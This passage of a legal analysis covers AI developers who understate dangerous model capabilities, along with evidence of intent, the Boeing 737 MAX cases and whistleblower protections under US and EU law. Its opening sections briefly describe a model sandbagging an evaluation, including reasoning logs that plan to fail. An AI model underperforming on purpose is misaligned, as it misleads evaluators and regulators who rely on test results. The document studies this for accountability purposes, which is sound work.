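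The managers could reply that they had a deadline, or that the test was dangerous. The most thorough way to measure a model's knowledge of biological weapons may be to train it further on that subject, which would create a more dangerous model. A court might accept this as a reason for not running the test, but it would not justify writing that the model "can solve no more than 30%". SB 53's exception would do little to protect a company that had banned a test to avoid a bad result. In the EU, the company might also have breached its separate duty under Article 55 to evaluate the model properly.

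The exception in SB 53 protects the developer best when the model itself sandbagged, because a company that ran good tests and believed the results acted honestly and reasonably. Even a court that adds up what a company's employees knew would not count information that existed only inside the model, since a model is not an employee.

The protection weakens if there were warning signs, such as a score far below that of an older and smaller model, or test logs in which the model's written reasoning included a plan to fail. If the executive had read those logs before she signed, it would become a case of knowledge or recklessness. If nobody had read them, a regulator could still argue that somebody should have. The FTC Act and section 11 could apply even without warning signs.

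### Which evidence is strongest

**Instructions to underperform** are the best evidence, because they can establish both that a model scored below its ability and why. For example, a developer might message its engineers, telling them to train a model to fail a biology test or to report whichever setting produced the lowest score. Training records can then confirm that the engineers did so. The developer's best defence is that the instruction had a legitimate purpose. Researchers deliberately build sandbagging models to practise detecting them, and developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, which can lower their scores. This defence works only if the developer kept the research model out of its official tests or disclosed the training that lowered the score.

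**Edited drafts** can show that somebody saw the 55% score and removed it, if one draft contains the figure and the next does not. The developer can answer that a reviewer found a mistake in the run or removed the figure for security reasons. Comments in the margin may settle the matter. A comment that "the marking script is broken" supports the developer, while "this would delay the launch" supports the enforcer. Lawyers' comments may be confidential under US law, but not if the client sought the advice to commit a crime or fraud.

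**Different settings for internal and external tests** are weaker evidence, since there are often good reasons for them. A developer may use older settings in its published tests so that readers can compare the results with those of previous models. It may also withhold its best tools from outsiders to protect trade secrets. The evidence becomes much stronger if the developer told outside evaluators that they had the best available set-up when it knew they did not. If it disclosed the difference to them, the evidence has little value.

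**Testimony** varies more in strength than any other kind of evidence. A witness who heard the executive discuss the 55% score can report what no document records, and one teller's testimony helped prove the Bank of New England's intent. The developer will argue that the witness misunderstood the result, has a grudge or hopes for a reward. Testimony that matches a message or a calendar entry may be nearly as strong as a written instruction, but without such support it may be only one person's word against another's.

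**Motive and timing** are the weakest evidence on their own. A developer that reported a score just below a threshold a week before a planned launch had a reason to lie, but every developer wants to launch on time, and a model that really is close to a threshold will often score just below it. Timing is more persuasive alongside logs of the company repeating the test until the score fell below the threshold and then stopping. The developer would then have to explain why it trusted only the last run.

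An enforcer can also use a company's conduct after it made the statement as evidence. The Bank of New England learned in August 1984 that investigators were looking at McDonough's withdrawals, but reported none of them until it received a subpoena the following May. The First Circuit let the jury treat this delay as evidence of the bank's earlier intent. A developer that discovers a mistake in its report and doesn't correct it risks the same inference. It could reply that it was still checking the new result, but that explanation would be more convincing after two weeks than after nine months.

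### The Boeing 737 MAX

The criminal cases over Boeing's 737 MAX show that the question of knowledge can turn out differently for a company and for the individual who dealt with the regulator. When the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy in January 2021, it alleged that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about changes to MCAS, the software involved in two crashes that killed 346 people, according to the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026).

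Prosecutors filed a deferred prosecution agreement on the same day, under which they would drop the charge if Boeing kept to certain terms. Boeing admitted responsibility for the acts in the charge, so no jury had to decide what anyone at the company had known. The agreement blamed the two employees, both technical pilots, and stated that senior management had not facilitated their conduct.

Prosecutors charged only one person, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX. They had a message from November 2016 that looked like an admission. After a session in a flight simulator, Forkner told a colleague in writing that MCAS was now active at low speed and added, "I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Two months later he asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

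The word "unknowingly" helped Forkner's defence on everything he had told the FAA before that session. Prosecutors had to prove that he understood afterwards that MCAS had changed and kept silent to deceive. His lawyers argued that he had been complaining about a faulty simulator, that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the change, and that the company had made him a scapegoat. In March 2022 a jury in Fort Worth took less than two hours to acquit him of all four counts of wire fraud.

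Juries do not give reasons, so the verdict does not show which argument succeeded. But the defence said that the engineers knew about the system while a different employee spoke to the regulator, which is a common problem in large companies. An AI company could have the same division between the team that tests a model and the executive who signs the report. A chat message that reads like a confession may also prove ambiguous once a jury hears about the software it refers to.

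Forkner's acquittal did not end the case against Boeing. In May 2024 the Justice Department told the court that the company had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty that year, according to The Daily Record's *US appeals court upholds decision to dismiss Boeing criminal case* (2026), but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea agreement in December.

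In May 2025, under a new administration, the department agreed not to prosecute. Boeing promised to pay or invest a further $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for the victims' families and safety measures. Fortune (2025) reported that the company could also choose its own compliance consultant instead of accepting an independent monitor.

O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. He had earlier written that Boeing's crime might be "the deadliest corporate crime in U.S. history", and he agreed with the families' lawyers that the new agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability", according to FlightGlobal. But he found that the department had not acted in bad faith and had given adequate reasons for dropping the case.

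The Fifth Circuit rejected the families' challenge in March 2026, holding that it had no power to review the merits of the dismissal, and refused to rehear the case in May, according to *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026). No jury ever decided whether Boeing itself had intended to deceive the FAA.

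## Whistleblower protections now in force

Often only an employee who saw the model score higher than reported can prove that the developer knew its report was false. Whether the law protects that employee from dismissal depends on where they work, what they report and whom they tell. The main protections come from California employment law, an EU directive and two US federal securities laws.

These laws generally protect an employee who had reasonable grounds for a report, and none of them requires the report to be correct.

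| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Any employee | A violation of state or federal law | A government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate |
| California Labor Code 1107.1 (part of SB 53) | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another such employee with authority to investigate |
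| EU Whistleblower Directive | Almost anyone who learned of the problem through work | A breach of the AI Act and many other EU laws | The employer, a national authority or an EU body; the public under certain conditions |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 806 | Employees of companies that file reports with the SEC, and of their contractors | Fraud or a breach of SEC rules | A federal agency, Congress, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate |
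| Dodd-Frank Act | Employees who have reported to the SEC in writing | A breach of securities law | The SEC |

### Reporting a violation of California law

California's general whistleblower law, *California Labor Code Section 1102.5* (2024), covers every industry. It prohibits employers from punishing an employee for reporting something the employee has "reasonable cause to believe" violates a state or federal statute, or a local, state or federal regulation.

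SB 53 made section 1102.5 much more useful to people at AI companies. Since January 2026, a materially false statement about catastrophic risk has been a violation of state law, so any employee can report one. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that employees previously had no legal protection for correcting a company's statements about its safety framework. A marketing employee who reported that a figure had disappeared from a system card would now have the same protection as the engineer who ran the test.

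"Reasonable cause" depends on what the employee knew at the time. An engineer who had read the log of a 55% run and then a report stating that the model could solve no more than 30% of the tasks would have a strong basis for her belief. She would keep her protection even if the marking software turned out to have been broken, provided she had no way of knowing. An employee who had only heard a rumour about a higher score would be in a weaker position.

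In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that section 1102.5 protects an employee's report even if the recipient already knows about the problem. The section therefore protects an engineer who complains about a missing score to the executive who removed it.

The section also protects an employee who refuses to take part in a violation, such as deleting the 55% figure from a draft. But that provision omits the words "reasonable cause to believe", so an employee who only refuses may have to show that the act would actually have broken the law. Reporting the problem as well is safer.

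Section 1102.5 has several limits that matter in concealment cases:

- It covers violations of US law only, so a report that the developer misled the European Commission qualifies only if the same conduct also seems to break a US law.
- It does not protect disclosures to journalists or the public.
- It does not stop an employer from acting against an employee who discloses trade secrets or breaks lawyer-client confidentiality. A developer could argue that an unpublished test score is a trade secret, although a separate federal law gives immunity for many confidential reports to the government.

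According to LawAI, the protection also applies only to people whose employment contract is under California law, so it may not cover staff in a developer's New York or London office.

### Reporting a danger that breaks no law

A developer can comply with SB 53 even if it tested a dangerous model weakly, as long as its framework allowed such testing and it reported the low score accurately. An employee who then discovers that the model can help someone make a biological weapon may have no violation to report under section 1102.5.

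*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) partly fills this gap by adding sections 1107 to 1107.2 to the Labor Code. These sections protect "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, but doesn't have to prove it.

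The Labor Code sections define catastrophic risk in nearly the same way as the rest of SB 53, but they refer to a frontier developer's foundation models in general, not only those above the computing threshold. A covered employee can therefore also report a danger from one of the company's smaller models.

Covered employees can also report violations of SB 53 itself under section 1107.1, so two protections overlap when they disclose a false capability report. Section 1107.1 has no exception for trade secrets, but its list of recipients is shorter and omits the Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' summaries of internal risk. An employee who wants to tell that office about a violation would have to rely on section 1102.5, which covers any government agency.

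Reports of danger may also lead to less action than reports of a violation. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. The Attorney General can pass a report on to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency. California's public records law does not apply to covered employees' reports. From January 2027 the Attorney General must publish anonymised, aggregated information about these reports each year, which should give outsiders a first indication of how many people use the law.

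### The anonymous internal channel

Large frontier developers must give covered employees a reasonable way to report catastrophic risks and SB 53 violations anonymously within the company. The developer must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, but it does not have to share a report with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it.

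These quarterly reports could affect a later concealment case, because a director who has read that engineers measured 55% can no longer claim to honestly believe the published 30%. If the company repeated the lower figure after that, it would find it much harder to rely on SB 53's good-faith exception.

An employee can file a report through the anonymous channel with only a good-faith belief, but can sue for retaliation under section 1107.1 only if they had reasonable cause for that belief. According to LawAI, an employee with a sincere but poorly supported concern may therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity, and have no claim under that section if the company punishes them.

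Anonymity may also be hard to preserve. If only four people ran a test, a report about it almost identifies its author. SB 53 does not expressly forbid a company from trying to identify the author, and it does not require the reporting channel to be independent of the company's lawyers or executives.

LawAI expects that section 1102.5 would protect any employee who used the channel to report a violation, because the reports go to people with authority to investigate. A company could still let only covered employees use the channel, which would make anonymous reporters easier to identify.

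### Proving retaliation and getting a remedy

Under section 1107.1, an employee who claims they were dismissed for reporting misconduct first has to show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor, though it need not have been the only or main reason. The developer then has to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. It must do so by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases. Section 1102.6 sets the same rule for claims under section 1102.5.

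Suppose a developer dismisses an engineer in a round of layoffs three weeks after her report. The timing and a message from her manager calling her disloyal could together show that the report contributed to her dismissal. The developer might still win if it had chosen whom to lay off before she made the report. It would probably lose if it added her name afterwards and her performance reviews were good.

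A covered employee can also ask a court for a temporary order, for example to stop a dismissal while the case continues. The court must consider whether refusing the order would discourage other employees from using their rights. An appeal does not automatically suspend the order.

The financial remedies are less clear. Section 1102.5 provides for a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, paid to the employee. That is 0.002% of a year's revenue for a company at the $500 million minimum for a large frontier developer. SB 53's own penalties of up to $1 million do not cover retaliation. LawAI considers $10,000 far too little to deter a large developer, but says a lawsuit for damages might.

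A successful employee can usually recover more than the penalty. According to California's workplace notice on section 1102.5, as displayed by CSUSB, a state university, employers may have to reinstate the employee and pay lost wages. Under both sections, courts can also order the employer to pay the employee's legal fees. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that SB 53 does not spell out back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, so the parties may have to litigate what is available. She adds that California employees can sue for wrongful dismissal under judge-made law when a dismissal violates public policy.

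### Objections to the design of SB 53

An earlier, broader version of the bill covered any "employee" who reported a critical risk, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened other safeguards.

The exclusion of contractors and outside evaluators is probably the most serious weakness for concealment cases. AI companies often use contractors to test models, and neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 clearly protects them, although some long-term contractors might persuade a court that they count as employees. According to Ganz and Koch's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, legislators cut protection for outside evaluation organisations at the last minute. An evaluator who reported that a developer had supplied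 a weakened model could therefore be sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement, or lose the next contract.

It is also unclear who counts as a covered employee. LawAI thinks a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, because theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident. A narrow reading might include only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risk. An engineer who runs dangerous-capability tests should qualify on either reading, but a software engineer who sees the same result by accident might not.

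Critics also object to the threshold of more than 50 deaths or injuries. New York's general whistleblower law, by comparison, covers a danger of significant harm to a single person. LawAI worries that employees will stay silent because they cannot calculate how many people a new kind of risk might hurt. Harm spread over several incidents may not count. Luskin argues that such qualifications invite long and expensive lawsuits.

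The threshold of more than 50 victims is easier to meet when the hidden ability concerns biological weapons than when it is, say, the ability to disable a single hospital's computers. An employee who reasonably believes that a model gives expert-level help with a pathogen can easily imagine that many victims.

The narrower design is defensible. LawAI accepts that the people responsible for these risks are usually best placed to judge them, so their reports will tend to be better informed. Reports about dangers that break no law also depend more on the reporter's judgement, because there is no legal rule to check them against. An office with little technical expertise could struggle to handle many such reports from people who had only heard about a test. Some reports will also contain details that could help someone misuse the model, which is a reason to limit who can pass them on.

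These arguments give much weaker support for excluding outside evaluators, who may understand a model's dangers as well as the company's staff do. They also do little to justify the 50-victim threshold, because an employee can be just as well informed about a risk to 20 people.

When a developer falsely reports a model's capabilities, the limits on covered employees matter less than critics suggest in their general objections. Any employee, covered or not, can report a violation of SB 53 under section 1102.5, and does not also have to estimate the number of victims. The limits matter most when a model is dangerous but the developer has not broken the law.

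### The EU Whistleblower Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, usually called the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards for protecting whistleblowers that each member state must write into its own law. Article 87 of the AI Act, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the directive to reports of breaches of the Act. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the directive did not automatically protect these reports until 2 August 2026. Some earlier reports could qualify under other subjects the directive covers, such as product safety or data protection.

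The directive protects a much wider circle of people than California does. It covers:

- employees, former employees and job applicants
- self-employed people, and anyone working for a contractor or supplier
- shareholders, directors, volunteers and trainees
- colleagues and relatives who might suffer for the report, and people who helped to make it.

An outside evaluator who learned through their work that a developer had misled the AI Office would therefore normally qualify. The directive also protects organisations that the whistleblower owns or works for, and its examples of retaliation include cancelling a contract for services. If a developer cancelled a testing company's contract because one of the company's engineers had reported the developer, the testing company could claim protection.

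The person must have had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and concerned a breach of a law within the directive's scope. "Information on breaches" includes reasonable suspicions, breaches that are very likely to happen, and attempts to conceal a breach. Conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule also counts as a breach, which could help an engineer whose company had used a technically accurate score to mislead the Commission.

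Whistleblowers can report inside the company or go directly to the authorities. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months after that. National authorities have three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases.

Under the directive, whistleblowers only have to show that they made the report and then suffered harm. The directive presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it had good reasons. The whistleblower's initial burden is lighter than in California, where the employee needs evidence that the report contributed to the harm. But the directive does not require the employer's evidence to be "clear and convincing", as California does.

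The directive also gives whistleblowers immunity from liability for disclosing confidential information, including trade secrets, if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. The immunity also covers how they obtained the information, unless obtaining it was itself a crime, such as hacking. They can receive full compensation under national law, and no employment contract can take these rights away. But a person who knowingly reports false information can face penalties.

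A directive normally binds private employers only through national law, so the details vary by country. artificialintelligenceact.eu cites a 2024 Commission report that found shortcomings in how several member states had written the directive into law, including in their measures against retaliation. An employee should therefore check the national law before reporting.

### Public disclosure

Neither section 1102.5 nor SB 53 expressly protects an employee who tells the public about a hidden capability. The EU directive does so under certain conditions, such as when the person has already reported to the authorities, with or without reporting internally first, and nobody took appropriate action within the time limit.

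A person can also go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage could be irreversible. They can do the same if they reasonably believe that reporting to the authorities would bring retaliation or would probably achieve little, for instance because someone may destroy the evidence.

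Both grounds could apply to AI, but neither is easy to judge in advance. A model that gives expert-level help with a pathogen might create a risk of irreversible damage if the developer is about to publish its weights. The danger is less obviously imminent if the company uses the model only internally. An employee who tells a newspaper about a missing score could lose the directive's protection if they did not tell an authority first and had no grounds for believing that one of these exceptions applied. Some countries protect disclosures to the press under separate laws.

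### The AI Office's channel

The European Commission's AI Office has its own reporting channel, described in *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. People with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models can send a report and documents anonymously in any EU language. They can then answer questions and follow the case through a secure inbox while remaining anonymous.

According to eucrim, the office acknowledges a report within seven working days and tells the person who made it within fourteen whether it can handle the case. It should give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Questions and answers between the office and that person could be valuable in a concealment case, because an investigator may need to know exactly which log to request from the developer.

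The directive gives people who report to EU bodies the same protection as people who report to national authorities. But before August 2026, national authorities were expected to offer the strongest protection, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, because it was not yet clear how the channels for AI Act reports would work. Someone worried about losing their job may want to report to both.

The AI Office's whistleblower channel accepts reports from people whom the EU whistleblower directive does not protect. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, EU law must govern the professional relationship for the directive to apply. People based in the EU are protected even if their contract is foreign, and people based elsewhere are protected if they work under an EU contract. An engineer in San Francisco with a California contract can write to the AI Office, but could not normally use the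 directive to challenge a dismissal.

Ganz and Koch suggest that US insiders might take their concerns to Europe if no American agency has enough expertise. They cite a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that Koch founded. Every respondent from a frontier AI company had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them, though people who chose to answer may be more worried than their colleagues.

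### Sarbanes-Oxley

Two US federal laws protect employees who report that a company has misled investors. Neither mentions AI, so an employee who reports a company's false claims about what its model can do has to connect those claims to securities law.

Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 applies mainly to publicly traded companies and to subsidiaries whose results appear in those companies' accounts. It therefore covers Google, Meta, SpaceX and, since its listing, Anthropic, but generally not OpenAI.

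Employees are protected when they report what they reasonably believe is securities, mail, wire or bank fraud, or a violation of an SEC rule. They can report internally, to a federal agency or, as Luskin notes, to a member of Congress, whereas it is unclear whether a legislator counts as a "federal authority" under SB 53.

A whistleblower's claim can depend on how the reported misconduct relates to investors. In *Sylvester v. Parexel* (2011), the US Labor Department's review board allowed a claim by two employees who had reported falsified data in a drug trial, although they had not described it as a fraud on shareholders. In *Nielsen v. AECOM* (2014), a federal appeals court rejected a claim by an engineer who had reported that a colleague falsely marked fire-safety designs as reviewed. The engineer had not plausibly explained why that would defraud the shareholders of a large company.

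A hidden capability in a listed developer's main product is closer to the drug trial, because a regulator's response could delay the product and reduce the company's value. An employee would be wise to explain this connection in the report rather than leave a court to infer it.

The burden of proof is the same as in California. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) that an employee does not have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate. Trevor Murray wrote market research at UBS, and federal rules required him to certify that it reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to skew it, and UBS dismissed him soon afterwards, in 2012. An evaluation engineer under pressure to report a lower score is in much the same position. Such claims can take many years. In 2025 an appeals court ordered a new trial in Murray's case because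 of a separate mistake in the jury instructions.

An employee who wins their case can get their job back, with back pay, interest, legal costs and compensation for other losses. The employee must first complain to the Labor Department within 180 days, and can take the case to federal court if the department has not reached a final decision within another 180 days. An employer cannot use an agreement made before the dispute to force the claim into private arbitration.

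Outside evaluators may have some protection too. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also covers employees of a listed company's private contractors. An engineer at a testing company could rely on it if her own employer dismissed her for reporting that its client had misled investors. Section 806 would not protect the testing company itself if the client cancelled its contract.

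### Dodd-Frank

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 applies to private companies as well as listed ones, so it is the more useful of the two laws for an OpenAI employee.

The main condition for protection under Dodd-Frank is that the employee reported to the SEC before the retaliation. Paul Somers, an executive at Digital Realty, told senior managers about suspected violations of securities law but never told the SEC, and the company dismissed him. The Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that Dodd-Frank did not protect him. The SEC's rules now require the report to be in writing.

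An employee can be protected even if the employer does not know about the SEC report. The Court explained that a person who reports to both the SEC and a manager has protection even if the employer retaliates only because of the internal report. An employee of a private developer can therefore gain protection for an internal complaint by writing to the SEC first.

Dodd-Frank provides for reinstatement, legal costs and twice the lost pay for an employee who suffers retaliation. The employee can sue directly in federal court and usually has at least three years to do so, but several appeals courts have allowed employers to insist on arbitration. The Act also offers financial awards for information that leads to large penalties.

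### An evaluation engineer's case

Suppose an engineer tests models for biological risks at a publicly traded AI developer in San Francisco. The developer's report to the EU AI Office states that a new model can solve no more than 30% of a set of hazardous tasks and therefore cannot give expert-level help with a weapon. Two weeks before the company sent the report, she tested the same version with ordinary tools and it scored 55%, and colleagues concluded that it could give such help. The report omits the higher score. The company has repeated the 30% figure in its public system card and assured investors that its tests found no sign that the model could give expert-level help.

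She should first make sure her belief is reasonable, for example by checking the version number and asking whether anyone found a fault in the 55% run. A dated record of what she saw and whom she told would help later. artificialintelligenceact.eu advises whistleblowers to get legal advice early and warns that improperly removing or deleting files could undermine their protection.

**California.** The claim that the model can solve no more than 30% appears to be a false statement about catastrophic risk, and SB 53 bans such statements no matter who receives them. The employee can report it to her manager or the Attorney General under both sections 1102.5 and 1107.1, because her job is to assess this kind of risk. She can also use the anonymous channel, although her colleagues may guess who wrote the report.

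Her position would be weaker if the file had said only that the model scored 30% in one attempt without tools. That sentence may be true, and omitting the higher score might break only EU law. She could rely on section 1102.5 only if she had reasonable cause to believe that the omission also made the developer's account misleading under SB 53 or broke another US law. As a covered employee, she could instead report the danger itself.

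She would take the greatest risk by writing only to the AI Office, the authority that the developer misled. The Office is neither the Attorney General nor a federal authority, and it is unclear whether a foreign regulator counts as a "government agency" under section 1102.5. The EU directive would not normally protect her because she works under a California contract. She could reduce the risk by also reporting to the California Attorney General, either first or at the same time.

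**The EU.** If she worked in the developer's Dublin office, she could report to the AI Office with full protection, even if every sentence in the file were true, because an incomplete answer can break the AI Act. She could also report through the Irish authorities' whistleblower channel. If the company then dismissed her, it would have to prove it had good reasons. She could tell the public if the authorities took no appropriate action in time, or earlier if she reasonably believed the company was about to destroy the test log.

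Under US federal law, Sarbanes-Oxley protects an employee who tells her company's chief lawyer that investors are relying on a false statement about its main product, provided her belief is reasonable. If the company dismissed her on 1 March, she would have until 28 August to complain to the Labor Department. Dodd-Frank would protect her too, but only if she had written to the SEC before 1 March.

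A whistleblower who earned $400,000 a year and was out of work for 18 months would lose $600,000 in pay. She could recover that amount under Sarbanes-Oxley, or twice as much, $1.2 million, under Dodd-Frank, although a court could reduce either figure if she had earned money elsewhere. If she had worked for a private developer such as OpenAI, she would normally have to rely on Dodd-Frank and California law.

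If she had run the same test for an outside evaluation company in San Francisco, SB 53 would not cover her, and section 1102.5 would restrain her own employer but probably not the developer. If her employer dismissed her, she might have a claim under Sarbanes-Oxley because the company was a contractor of a listed company. She would probably have no claim under any of these laws if the developer stopped hiring her employer.

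## Secrecy agreements, rewards and the proposed federal whistleblower law

Whistleblower laws mostly help employees after a company has punished them for reporting something. Many employees never report anything, because they have signed secrecy agreements or could lose shares or the right to live in the United States.

### What keeps employees silent

A non-disclosure agreement is a promise to keep company information secret, and a non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise the company. An engineer who had signed a non-disclosure agreement could not publish an unreported 55% test score. If she had also signed a non-disparagement agreement, she could not publicly call the company's safety report misleading, even if she relied only on published facts.

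Such agreements can deter people from making reports that the law protects. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) quotes an AI worker who knew of no way to report to the government and believed that reporting would have breached a confidentiality agreement. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal for using official channels.

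AI companies also give staff much of their pay in shares or similar rights. These usually vest (become the employee's own) over several years, and dismissed employees normally lose the unvested part. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, cite self-reported data that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, 44–57% of it in equity. Even vested equity in a private company may be hard to sell without the company's cooperation.

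Trade-secret claims are another threat, because a developer can argue that an unpublished test result has commercial value. Wilson and colleagues think the details of a safety process might be a trade secret but a finding of substantial risk might not be. They also found few examples of whistleblowers revealing trade secrets.

Foreign employees may have the most to lose. Many work on visas such as the H-1B, which require an employer's sponsorship. If they lose their job, they usually have at most 60 days to find another sponsor, change their status or leave the country. A court that awards back pay two years later cannot easily undo a family's move abroad or a lost application for permanent residence.

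### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in 2024. The company asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which also barred them from acknowledging that it existed. Those who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity. Kokotajlo refused, putting nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

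Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it was dropping the non-disparagement terms in most cases.

In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because many of the risks they feared were not illegal. They asked AI companies to:

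- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and stop threatening vested pay to prevent it
- set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- let staff raise concerns about risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

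OpenAI employees complained to the SEC in July. According to Wilson and colleagues, the employees alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up rewards that Congress intended for whistleblowers. The employees also argued that OpenAI had misled investors by failing to keep its public safety promises. The complaint was still unresolved in June 2025.

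A weakness of the argument about investors was that employees would have had no broken promise to report if OpenAI had promised nothing about safety. SB 53 has since reduced this problem by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

Wilson and colleagues credit the open letter with ending OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements, while Sayidali and colleagues credit press coverage. Press coverage is the more likely cause, because OpenAI announced the change before the letter appeared. OpenAI also stated that it did not "prohibit" disclosures to law enforcement agencies. Wilson and colleagues object that this did not clearly promise that OpenAI would not punish such disclosures, and did not appear to cover disclosures to Congress.

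The 2024 dispute was about safety in general, and nobody alleged that OpenAI had understated a test result. But the same agreement would have barred a former employee bound by it from telling the public that a capability report was false.

### Limits on secrecy agreements

SEC Rule 21F-17 bars anyone from impeding direct communication with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones, and the SEC does not have to show that an agreement silenced anyone.

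Two of the SEC's cases resemble the allegations against OpenAI. In 2015 KBR, an engineering company, paid $130,000 because it had made witnesses in internal investigations promise not to discuss the investigations without its lawyers' approval. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 because its severance agreements made departing staff give up whistleblower awards. These penalties are tiny for a large AI company, but the SEC has imposed much bigger ones.

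Rule 21F-17 protects communication with the SEC but does not mention documents. Courts have been more sympathetic to employees who copied the few files they needed for a report than to those who downloaded everything they could access. The engineer with the 55% score would be safer taking the log of that run than the whole evaluation folder, and safer still only describing the log to the SEC, which could then demand it.

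A separate federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), gives people immunity from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade-secret law. It covers two kinds of disclosure:

- a confidential disclosure to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, made solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law
- a disclosure in a court document filed under seal, meaning that the public cannot read it.

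An employee who sues for retaliation can also give the trade secret to her lawyer and use it in the case, as long as any document containing it stays under seal. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements with employees and contractors. An employer that leaves it out cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from that employee or contractor under the federal trade-secret statute.

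The table applies both rules to a test log that contains trade secrets and suggests that a developer misled investors.

| Recipient of the log | Does Rule 21F-17 stop the developer from blocking the disclosure? | Does section 1833(b) give immunity? |
|---|---|---|
| SEC staff | Yes | Yes, if she sends it in confidence |
| California's Attorney General | No | Yes, if she sends it in confidence |
| Her own lawyer | No | Yes, if the purpose is to report a suspected violation |
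| The EU AI Office | No | Probably not, because it is not a federal, state or local authority |
| A journalist | No | No |

Section 1833(b) has two gaps that matter for AI. First, it requires a suspected violation of law, so it may not cover an employee who reports a dangerous model to the Attorney General when the developer has broken no law. SB 53 protects some such reports from retaliation and forbids contracts that prevent them, but it does not expressly give immunity from trade-secret claims. Second, Section 1833(b) does not mention breach of contract. A developer could still sue over the confidentiality agreement, though a court might refuse to enforce an agreement that stops someone from reporting a crime.

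### Rewards

The SEC pays awards to people who voluntarily give it original information that leads to a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million. It sets each award at 10–30% of the money collected. The whistleblower does not have to be an employee.

The False Claims Act offers a reward through a qui tam suit, which a private person brings on the government's behalf. The person files the complaint under seal and gives the evidence to the Justice Department, which decides whether to take over the case. The person normally receives 15–25% of the money recovered if the department takes over, and 25–30% if it does not.

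The table uses an invented SEC case and the earlier example in which a federal agency lost $2 million on an AI model and recovered three times that amount. It leaves out the False Claims Act's separate penalties for each false claim.

| Case | Money recovered | Whistleblower's share |
|---|---|---|
| SEC case for misleading investors | $20 million | $2 million to $6 million |
| Qui tam suit that the government joins | $6 million | $900,000 to $1.5 million |
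| Qui tam suit that the government does not join | $6 million | $1.5 million to $1.8 million |
| Maximum SB 53 penalty for one violation | $1 million | Nothing |
| Maximum AI Act fine for a provider with €20 billion in turnover | €600 million | Nothing |

The laws that deal most directly with capability concealment therefore offer no reward. To get one, an insider has to show that the developer also cheated investors or a government buyer, which gives her a financial reason to go first to the SEC or the Justice Department. She can also report to California's Attorney General or the EU AI Office, which might be better placed to act on a dangerous model.

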